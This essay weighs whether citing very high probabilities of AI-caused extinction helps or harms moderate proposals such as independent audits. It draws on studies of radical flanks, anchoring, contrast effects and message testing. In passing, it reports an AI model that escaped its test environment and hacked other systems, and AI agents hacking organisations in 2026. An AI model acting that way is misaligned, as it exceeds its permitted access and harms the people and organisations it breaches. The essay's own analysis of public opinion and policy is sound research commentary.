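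Schifeling and Hoffman analysed about 42,000 articles on climate change published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. From these they built a network of the people and issues in the debate. An issue is central in such a network if it has links to many other issues, especially central ones. According to *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017), they first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then looked at how the idea of divestment separated from its promoters and entered the mainstream, and finally measured how the rest of the debate changed.

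Liberal climate issues became much more central, with their average score rising by 97% and the carbon tax's by 134%. Most of the rise came between late 2012 and 2013, when the campaign's score also rose. Both fell from the end of 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed above their earlier level. Schifeling and Hoffman read this as a positive radical flank effect.

Other events could also explain the timing. Hurricane Sandy hit the American east coast in October 2012, and severe weather was one of the issues that became more central. Carbon pollution was another, and President Obama used that phrase for the climate plan he announced in June 2013. The study had no comparison country without a divestment campaign. An issue can also become central because its opponents keep attacking it, so the scores don't show that support for a carbon tax increased, and Congress did not pass one in those years.

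The study's failed case may be more useful for AI. Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything* was at least as radical as McKibben's campaign, but had much less effect on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that a radical idea has to be close enough to mainstream views for other people to translate it. Their article for The Conversation describes how divestment turned into a discussion of "stranded assets", meaning fossil fuel reserves that may lose their value, which investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England then took up. Schifeling and Hoffman found no such translation for Klein's attack on capitalism. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the data cover little more than a year after Klein's book came out.

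If the idea is right, a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI may have more influence than a 95% estimate. Insurers and safety regulators already deal with small chances of disaster, and can respond by requiring tests or audits. They could probably do little in response to an estimate of near-certain extinction except support a halt.

### Moderate options beside extreme ones

Experiments on policy choices give clearer evidence that an extreme idea can help a moderate one without disruption. In six survey experiments on American policy questions, published in 2017, participants answered questions about moderate liberal and moderate conservative policies. Some also saw a more extreme option on one side, which made the moderate policy on that side look more centrist and increased support for it.

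An extreme option could make a moderate policy more popular if people prefer whichever policy seems closest to their own position. Imagine a voter at 50 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), who places the moderate liberal policy at 30 and the moderate conservative one at 65. The conservative policy is closer, at 15 points away rather than 20. If an extreme liberal option makes the moderate liberal policy look like a 38, that policy is now 12 points away and the voter switches to it, even though the voter's own position is still 50. The experiments fit this account, since the extreme options changed where people placed the policies, but there was no sign that they changed what people wanted.

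The effect also applies to politicians and parties. In three survey experiments in Israel, *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* (2017) found that voters saw a candidate or party as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared alongside it.

Extreme policies helped moderate ones here, but radical demands made no significant difference in the protest experiments. One plausible reason is that participants here were choosing between rival answers to the same question, whereas Simpson and colleagues' participants rated one organisation at a time and could like both or neither.

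A legislator who has to choose between doing nothing, requiring audits and imposing a halt faces a choice similar to the one in the policy experiments. A call for a halt may well make audits look like the centrist choice. But a p(doom) isn't one of the options, so it can change how moderate audits look only if people take it to imply a halt or compare it with someone else's p(doom), which is a question about numerical anchors. These experiments are therefore better evidence that radical *demands* about AI can help moderate proposals than that high estimates can.

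### An audience at Harvard

The most relevant study of AI measured persuasion. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of his and Yudkowsky's book, then Kestin, a physicist, put counterarguments to him before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

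The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

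This suggests that someone with an extreme position can persuade an interested audience, unlike the short written warnings in Field's experiment. But there was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him. The audience was also unusual, because 93% already agreed at least somewhat that the risk should be a global priority. Most importantly, Kestin and Soares didn't ask about audits, transparency or any other moderate proposal, so we can't tell whether attendees who left more worried became keener on audits or lost interest in them.

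### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could test the flank effect of a p(doom) directly. Participants would read a short article in which an AI researcher warns that AI could cause human extinction. The article would have three versions, identical except that the researcher gives no probability, a 10% probability or a 95% probability. Participants would then read a proposal for independent audits of advanced AI models, either from the same researcher or from another one who gives no estimate, and rate their support for it. This makes six groups. A seventh should read only the proposal, to show whether the warning itself makes a difference.

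If contrast matters most, hearing a 95% estimate should raise support for audits mainly when a different researcher proposes them. If assimilation matters most, hearing that estimate should lower support even when the proposal comes from someone else. Persuasion should raise support for audits whoever proposes them, though perhaps by less at 95% than at 10% if people find the higher figure hard to believe. It is important to test the version where one researcher both gives the estimate and proposes the audits, because many real speakers combine an alarming estimate with a modest request, as Amodei does.

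The experiment would need to be large. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number of people in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found, n is 16 / 0.14², or about 800 people per group. Seven groups would require about 5,700 people.

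Even that may be too few, because each group needs about 2,000 people if the effect of words is closer to the 0.09 from the peaceful groups above. Testing whether the effect of a 95% estimate depends on who makes the proposal requires comparing two differences, which doubles the number needed per group, to about 1,600 for a gap of 0.14.

The time between reading the two texts also matters, because a longer gap may favour assimilation, as Simpson and colleagues warn. Outside experiments, people often read about the radicals alone. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, gave 1,907 British participants a single news report about climate activists who used either moderate or radical tactics, then let them donate to a climate charity from money they had just earned. Participants gave 22.1% of their earnings after reading about moderate tactics and 20.9% after reading about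 radical ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). In the AI experiment, some participants could be asked to read the warning a week before the proposal.

The experiment should also measure support for audits and support for a halt separately. Survey respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a 7-point scale. That question would be useful for comparison with other studies, but someone who wants a halt and someone who wants audits could both give it a seven.

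It would also help to test the estimate inside a realistic message. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of liberals and conservatives and recorded their reactions as they listened. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety guardrails that worked with both sides began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. A p(doom) may have a different effect at the end of such a message than as a headline.

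## Does a very high number make lower estimates and milder policies look moderate?

Hearing a very high p(doom) could have two effects that are easy to confuse. Anchoring pulls people's own estimates toward the number they heard, while contrast changes how extreme another number or a policy seems. If a woman who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% hears Yampolskiy's 99%, anchoring might lead her to raise her estimate to 12%. With contrast, she might stay at 5% but no longer find Hubinger's "over 10%" alarming.

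Anchoring could give a listener her own reason to want moderate measures such as audits, while contrast would only make the people who ask for them seem more reasonable. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher has to ask the listener for her own probability and, separately, how extreme she finds someone else's 10%. Asking only whether the risk is "high" or "low" would confuse them, because a listener who has just heard 99% may call 12% low even though it is more than double her earlier estimate.

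### How anchoring works

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

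Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced a way to measure the size of the effect in 1995. A calibration group first answers the questions without seeing any anchor. The researchers then take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for new participants, so both anchors are numbers that some people would have given anyway. The anchoring index is

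(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

If the same index applied to p(doom), an audience that heard 95% would give estimates about 31 points higher than an audience that heard 10%. The real difference would probably be much smaller. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.83 standard deviations, about six times the gain for moderates that Simpson and colleagues found, and the effect remains large after corrections for publication bias. But it shrinks or disappears when people merely come across a number without being asked to compare their answer with it,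 which is how newspaper readers usually see a p(doom).

The effect also shrinks or disappears when people know the number is random, so the wheel of fortune study may exaggerate how strong anchoring is in general. In this respect, a p(doom) should have more influence than a wheel, because it comes from someone who claims to know something. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* supports this with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people, in which anchors that carried less information about the answer had weaker effects. However, a listener who moves towards 95% because the speaker seems well informed is partly taking advice, which makes anchoring hard to distinguish from persuasion.

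In the same experiment, anchoring was weaker among people who felt they knew more about the subject. So if a very high p(doom) anchors anyone, it is most likely to anchor newcomers to the debate.

### Implausible anchors

Anchors can shift people's estimates even when they seem absurd, as 95% does to many people. In 1984, George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and the question affected their estimates. Asking whether Gandhi lived to 140 has a similar effect on guesses about his age at death.

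Researchers disagree about whether absurd anchors shift estimates more than believable ones. Two papers from 2001, one by Mussweiler and Strack and the other by Wegener and colleagues, support the view that moderate anchors have a stronger effect. In the newer experiment on 1,968 people, more extreme anchors had a larger effect. That experiment deserves considerable weight because it was large and preregistered, but its result may not apply to absurd anchors, since an anchor can be extreme without being absurd.

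Part of the disagreement may be about whether to measure a very high number's total anchoring effect or how much it adds over a lower number. Suppose hearing 50% raises a listener's estimate by 10 points and hearing 95% raises it by 12. Going from 50% to 95% would then add only 2 points of anchoring, while accounting for most of the speaker's loss of credibility.

Anchors work partly because people dislike making large adjustments. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports experiments that used the last digit of participants' phone numbers to change how extreme an adjustment seemed. The digit influenced participants even though they could see it was arbitrary. In one experiment, participants were less likely to move at least six units from an anchor if six was the largest move allowed than if they could move up to 15. By this logic, a listener who starts from 95% may feel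 that coming down to 40% is already a big concession. But listeners don't have to start from 95%, and those who think the speaker is a crank may ignore the number.

### A worked example of contrast

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed the standard model of contrast, the range-frequency model, in the 1960s. He wanted to explain how people sort things such as numbers or squares into categories from "very small" to "very large". In his model, a judgement is an average of two things: where a value lies between the lowest and highest values the person has in mind, and where it ranks among them. For a value x in a set of n values,

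- range score R = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
- frequency score F = (rank − 1) / (n − 1), counting ranks from the lowest value
- judged extremity = w × R + (1 − w) × F

Here w is the weight on the range, and a weight of 0.5 treats range and rank equally.

Suppose someone has heard five estimates of p(doom): 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The 10% estimate is halfway along the range, so R is 0.5. It is the fourth lowest of five, so F is 3/4. Its extremity is the average of R and F, 0.625. If the person then hears 95% and 99%, the range extends to 99%, and R falls to 10/99, or about 0.10. The 10% estimate is now the fourth lowest of seven, so F falls to 3/6 and its extremity falls to 0.30.

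| Estimate | Extremity among five estimates | Extremity after adding 95% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.43 |

These scores illustrate the model and are not data on AI. In the model, people who give the 20% estimate gain most from contrast, because their estimate goes from the most extreme in the set to slightly below the midpoint. The 1% estimate hardly changes because it already looked low.

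The model also predicts that very high estimates make the 10% estimate look more moderate than fairly high ones do, but that a few are enough. Adding estimates of 25% and 30% instead of 95% and 99% would lower the extremity of the 10% estimate only to 0.42. Adding 99% alone would lower it to 0.35, so adding 95% as well makes little further difference.

All of this depends on which numbers people compare. Someone who dismisses 95% and 99% as jokes may leave them out of the comparison, and then the 10% estimate is back at 0.625. Others may compare it with the risks from planes or medicines, and next to those 10% is shockingly high regardless of Yampolskiy's estimate. The model can't predict which comparison a newspaper reader will make.

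Contrast may also change only the words people use. People can call a man who is 1.85 metres tall short for a professional basketball player without changing their estimate of his height. Likewise, someone who calls a 10% estimate "moderate" after hearing 99% may not have changed her mind about the danger or about audits. The change in wording could still matter if it gets a moderate speaker invited to a hearing, but it is much smaller than a change of opinion.

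In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI before putting the chance of extinction at about 15%. The anecdote suggests that labels like "optimist" are flexible. Perhaps the high numbers in circulation had made 15% sound low. Karger's explanation is that even very smart people are bad at judging small probabilities.

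### Answer formats and stated risk

For AI, the clearest evidence concerns how people respond to the numbers in a questionnaire. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. Overall, the mean estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

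Some poll participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower answers, even before reading an argument. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggests that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Context plausibly changed the p(doom) people stated, though it could have changed what they were willing to report more than what they believed.

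Part of the test also resembles an anchoring experiment. One argument appealed to expert opinion and included the claim that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction. It did worse than any other argument at raising people's estimates, probably because, as a reader of the post pointed out, most people had started above 5% and moved towards the experts' number. If so, an estimate that researchers find frightening can reassure members of the public who started with a higher one.

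This result calls for caution. If the 500 people were spread evenly, only about 45 read each argument. In the main poll, 65% of participants didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, so each argument's ranking depends on about 16 people who changed their answer. A control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, was among the three most "compelling". Nobody in the test saw a very high expert estimate, so we can't tell from it whether an estimate of 95% would raise people's answers as 5% may have lowered them.

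FRI found that the question's format had a much larger effect. It asked 912 American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%, or 1 in 50. Then it asked the same people again, this time giving examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and having them fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

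FRI had changed both the format and the examples, so we can't say how much each contributed. Karger suspected that the examples themselves anchored people's answers. When his team removed the least likely examples in follow-up work, several people picked the lowest probability still on the list. He told Rodriguez that these people might be badly calibrated, or they might just mean that the risk is very low.

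Many members of the public seem to have a vague sense of the danger, which they translate into whatever number the question makes seem natural. This weakens the argument that anchoring helps moderates. If hearing a 95% estimate raises someone's answer from 2% to 10%, that person may be no more concerned than before, and so have no new reason to support audits.

### Do people move towards the extreme estimate?

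Participants in FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament also debated each other's estimates. AI experts initially put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.5%. By the end, the experts had come down to 3% and the superforecasters to 0.38%, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the higher number after months of exposure to it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

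A later FRI project brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried group averaged about 25% and the sceptics 0.1%. The two groups had barely converged after spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Merely hearing a higher number evidently has little effect on people who already have a worked-out position.

Newcomers may be different, as the Harvard event with Soares suggests. The average estimate there rose by only about 6 points. Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because answers were grouped into 20-point bands and the median moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Among people who knew a little about the topic, the average rose by 12 points. People's estimates before the event didn't depend significantly on how much they knew, so the larger rise among newcomers wasn't just due to a lower starting point.

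Either anchoring or learning from Soares's arguments would explain why newcomers shifted more. The audience heard the arguments and the near-certain conclusion together, and no group heard only one. Attendees also became more confident in their answers, especially those who changed their estimates. This fits learning slightly better, because an arbitrary number gives people no obvious reason to feel more confident.

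### Audits as the compromise option

A 10% estimate of AI doom could come to seem moderate without making audits seem moderate too. Research on consumer choice suggests how the two might be linked. In 1989, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson showed that a product tends to gain buyers when a new option turns it into the middle one, which is known as the compromise effect. He argued that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify, and a middle option is easy to defend against both extremes.

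In a well-known 1992 experiment, Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between two Minolta cameras priced at about $170 and $240, and they split evenly. When the choice included a third camera at about $470, 57% of people picked the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two cameras, the share who picked the $240 model rose from 50% to 72%.

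A call for a halt could make audits the middle option in the same way, which fits the policy experiments described earlier. As in those experiments, the effect would come from the added option rather than from a probability estimate.

The camera example also shows how a moderate option could lose. The middle camera came out ahead because few people wanted the expensive one, but 48% of American adults in the Politico poll wanted a pause. Suppose people are evenly split between audits and no new rules, and 40% of them would choose a halt if it were offered. Audits would then keep their 50% only if support for no new rules fell from 50% to 10%. But a camera buyer picks only one option, whereas a legislator who prefers a halt can still vote for audits when they are the only proposal up for a vote.

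### The door-in-the-face technique

Another possible link is the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 by asking university students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. When the researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, 50% agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request.

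Cialdini's team thought reciprocity explained why people agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the larger request. The person asking appears to make a concession by settling for less, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. This requires the same person to make both requests. When Yudkowsky asks for a halt and an auditing organisation then asks for audits, neither has conceded anything, because Yudkowsky still wants the halt and the auditors never asked for one.

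Cialdini's team also tested whether refusing one person's large request makes people more likely to accept a smaller one from someone else. In their second experiment, 56% of students agreed to the smaller request when it came from the person they had just refused, 11% when it came from a different person, and 32% when they had heard no large request. Each group had about 20 students, so the drop from 32% to 11% could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the refusal helped a different requester.

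The first experiment also included a group that only heard the large request described before hearing the smaller one. If contrast were enough, the trip to the zoo should have seemed easy to them too. 25% of them agreed to it, which is closer to the 17% agreement among students who never heard of the large request than to the 50% among those who had refused it. A legislator who has read about calls for a halt is more like the students who heard the description than those who turned down a request in person.

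The basic technique has held up in the one replication listed in FORRT's database of replications, under the entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*. Genschow and colleagues repeated the 1975 study in 2021 and got compliance rates about as high as the original ones. They wrote on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the result shows some classic findings can last across time and cultures.

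The technique might therefore work for a single organisation that asks a legislator for a halt, accepts a refusal and then proposes audits. But the legislator might agree to audits in a meeting and then not vote for them. According to Medical Xpress (2012), a research review by the communication researcher Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique gets people to agree to a request but is far less successful at getting them to hand over money.

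## Do very high estimates discredit other warnings about AI?

Very high estimates of AI doom could discredit milder warnings. A listener hears that extinction is 95% likely and doesn't believe it. She then trusts the speaker less, and eventually distrusts others who seem to belong to the same camp, including an auditor who has never stated a p(doom). Psychologists have good evidence that people resist claims far from their own views, and the protest experiments showed that a group loses much of its support when it makes an extreme demand. But no study appears to have tested whether distrust of people with high estimates spreads to people with moderate proposals on AI.

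Strong disbelief need not do moderates much harm, because not everyone who doubts an estimate will distrust the speaker, and not everyone who distrusts the speaker will distrust moderates. Suppose 40% of an audience finds the 95% estimate unbelievable, half of those people trust the speaker less as a result, and a quarter of that half go on to distrust the auditor. The auditor then loses the trust of 5% of the audience (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the share who go on to distrust the auditor.

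### Claims far from the listener's own view

In a 1963 experiment, Elliot Aronson, Judith Turner and Merrill Carlsmith had students rank stanzas of poetry and then read an essay praising one they had ranked low. The essay disagreed slightly, moderately or strongly with the student's ranking. The researchers told some students that the poet T. S. Eliot had written it and others that a student at a teachers' college had. Students who thought they were reading Eliot changed their minds more the further the essay was from their own view. Those who thought they were reading another student changed their minds most when the disagreement was moderate.

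Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko found a similar pattern in 1966 with essays on how much sleep people need. Depending on the participant, the essay recommended eight hours a night, seven, six and so on down to none. Essays attributed to a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist changed opinions most when they recommended one hour, while those attributed to a YMCA director did so when they recommended three.

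A simple formula, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from either study, produces the same pattern:

shift = k × d × (1 − d / D)

Here d is the gap between the speaker's estimate and the listener's, k is the share of a small gap that the listener would close, and D is the gap at which she would ignore the speaker altogether. The table assumes that her estimate starts at 5%, k is 0.4, and D is 100 points for a speaker she trusts a little and 200 for one she trusts a lot.

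| Estimate she hears | Rise in her own estimate, speaker trusted a little | Rise in her own estimate, speaker trusted a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 9.9 points | 14.0 points |
| 95% | 3.6 points | 19.8 points |

Whether 95% is too extreme to persuade a listener depends on who says it. Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, can probably persuade her with a higher estimate than a stranger online could. Even the less trusted speaker raises her estimate from 5% to 8.6% by saying 95%. An extreme claim can persuade people less than a moderate one and still leave them more worried than before, which would help moderates a little.

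80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* urges readers to tell friends and colleagues candidly about their concerns. It argues that people learn which views are reasonable from smart people they trust, and that candour has already changed many minds. The idea fits the Eliot result, though the AI incidents of 2026 could also explain why more people are worried.

It isn't clear how many people find human extinction from AI implausible. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the Politico poll, about one in six adults already agreed with the most extreme forecasters.

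These answers are hard to reconcile with the very low estimates FRI got from American graduates. Some people may call an outcome "somewhat likely" when they only mean that they can imagine it. The polls therefore suggest that most Americans don't find a warning of extinction absurd, but they don't show how many would believe a figure of 95%.

### Dire warnings about the climate

People might also reject a warning because it upsets them. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this with messages about global warming. In one experiment, 97 students read an article that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, the devastating ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful one reduced it. In a second experiment with 45 people, participants who were prompted to think of the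 world as fair before watching a dire video became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

These samples are too small to be conclusive, especially because the claim is about a difference between two kinds of people. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a larger study, which compared eleven climate interventions with about 59,000 participants in 63 countries. It didn't test beliefs about fairness, so it wasn't a replication. The intervention that used gloomy facts increased people's sharing of climate information the most. But none of the eleven increased the effort people put into a task that funded tree planting, so gloomy messages may spread without leading to much action.

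The two endings in the first experiment also differed in whether they offered a solution, not in how likely they made disaster seem. A warning that gives a high p(doom) and then explains what governments could do about it is in some ways closer to the hopeful ending. If Feinberg and Willer are right, a practical proposal such as audits could make a frightening warning easier to accept.

### Does distrust spread to other people?

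The protest experiments give the best evidence, which is mildly reassuring for moderates. Support for moderate groups did not measurably fall when another group made a radical demand. But each group in those experiments had its own name.

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, describes how "AI safety", a term that a small group had used for catastrophic risks, came to cover biased algorithms and the diversity of AI-generated images as well. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. Some people in the industry feared that conservatives might come to see all AI safety as "woke AI", which would hurt work on extinction and bioweapons too. Critics of high estimates usually describe the opposite effect, in which warnings of extinction discredit more moderate concerns.

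By September 2026, some journalists were drawing finer distinctions between the factions in the AI debate. Texas Public Radio said the debate "is not a simple clash between two opposing sides" and described the factions separately, including two on the political right that disagree about regulation. People who see the factions described this way are more likely to contrast moderates with radicals. Opponents who call everyone a "doomer" encourage people to group moderates with radicals instead.

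Legislators may react differently from the public. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a narrow focus on extinction can make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like "mere science fiction", and could persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. Either reaction could plausibly weaken support for ordinary safety rules.

A British campaign provides some evidence against the worry about lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the campaign group ControlAI started with no contacts in December 2024 and got 125 parliamentarians from several parties to sign a statement within sixteen months. The statement recognises the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the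 Commons.

At least 125 politicians signed an extinction warning combined with a demand for regulation. The assessment is favourable to the campaign and recommends more funding for it, but it can't show how many politicians the word "extinction" put off. Signing a statement that a risk exists also takes much less conviction than accepting an estimate of 95%.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

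As soon as the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023, critics complained that such warnings distracted from other concerns. In VentureBeat's *AI experts challenge ‘doomer’ narrative, including ‘extinction risk’ claims*, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said the attention to extinction "takes the air out of more pressing issues". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said it drowned out people describing real harms. This distraction doesn't require disbelief, since a reader could accept the extinction warning completely and stop caring about biased algorithms as a result.

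Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the New York Times.

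Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.45).

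The fall in the second experiment was probably at least partly due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the fall was just short of significance (p = 0.051). The p-value in the third experiment implies a 95% interval of about −0.18 to 0.40, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42.

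This is also indirect evidence against the idea that extinction talk discredits other warnings. If the headlines had made all concern about AI look hysterical, participants should have taken bias and misinformation less seriously, and on the whole they didn't. But the experiments varied the topic of the headlines, not a stated probability of extinction, and participants rated the harms rather than the people warning about them. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas legislatures have limited time for hearings. Hearings on extinction could displace hearings on bias even if everyone remained just as worried about bias.

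Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, also asked about support for AI governance and policies and about a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers would be more useful for judging how extinction warnings affect support for moderate proposals, but the article reports results only for people's ratings of AI's risks and benefits. The data are public, so another researcher could compare support for regulation between people who read extinction headlines and people who read none.

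### Last place in the message tests

Extinction warnings do badly when researchers ask which messages would move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

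The method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people pick the best and worst messages, so it is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works or backfires. Even if all 18 messages made someone more supportive of regulation, that person would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme's score was about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

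A British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes Social Change Lab's preregistered study of 3,467 adults from March 2026. On an index of how willing people were to act after reading about different harms, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Extinction came last in both the British and American tests, but jobs did much better in the American one, so the ranking of the other themes may depend on the country or the method.

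By the end of the British study, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people more or less likely to sign.

A message can also fail to appeal to people without making them distrust the speaker. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. None of these reasons requires distrust of the speaker. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and still be more willing to write to a politician about her daughter's chatbot than about extinction.

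If years of extinction warnings had discredited the subject, public concern about losing control of AI should have fallen, but accounts of the trend conflict. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, research by the Seismic Foundation found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, write that polls show it holding steady at around 60%. Differences in the questions could easily produce a gap that large, so both figures are weak evidence about the warnings' effect.

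The organisations behind both message tests want the public to demand AI regulation. Trippenbach's co-authors include staff of the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and the team accepts in its paper that existential risk is real. Social Change Lab promised advice for AI campaigners and briefings for their funders in its funding request, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Neither team had an obvious reason to make extinction messages look bad, but because they advise people on which message to use, they had a reason to hope that the choice matters.

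The results from the Harvard event are more favourable to an extreme speaker. Of the 35 attendees who changed their estimates of AI doom, 29 raised them, so the audience doesn't seem to have lost faith in Soares. However, 40 of the 129 people who answered beforehand did not answer again afterwards, so Kestin and Soares had to leave them out. Those 40 may include people whom Soares put off. If all 40 had lowered their estimates, the totals would have been 46 down and 29 up.

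Both authors also had a stake in the result, since Soares was promoting his book and Kestin was the moderator. The survey did not ask whether attendees trusted Soares, and it told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who answered 70% could therefore believe that regulation would greatly reduce the risk, and could strongly support moderate proposals.

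### Critics who want safety measures

Some people who think extinction warnings do harm also support AI safety measures. In an October 2026 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the warnings are sincere but "simply wrong and counterproductive to AI safety". They accept that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes, including some that AI makes worse. They also think that Amodei's claim about swarms of AI agents taking over the internet deserves study.

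Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the media favour existential risk over better-grounded concerns. Their main example is the coverage of two events in 2026. The news that summer that AI agents had hacked other organisations made only a few headlines. Coxon's resignation and his warning about extinction then received vastly more attention.

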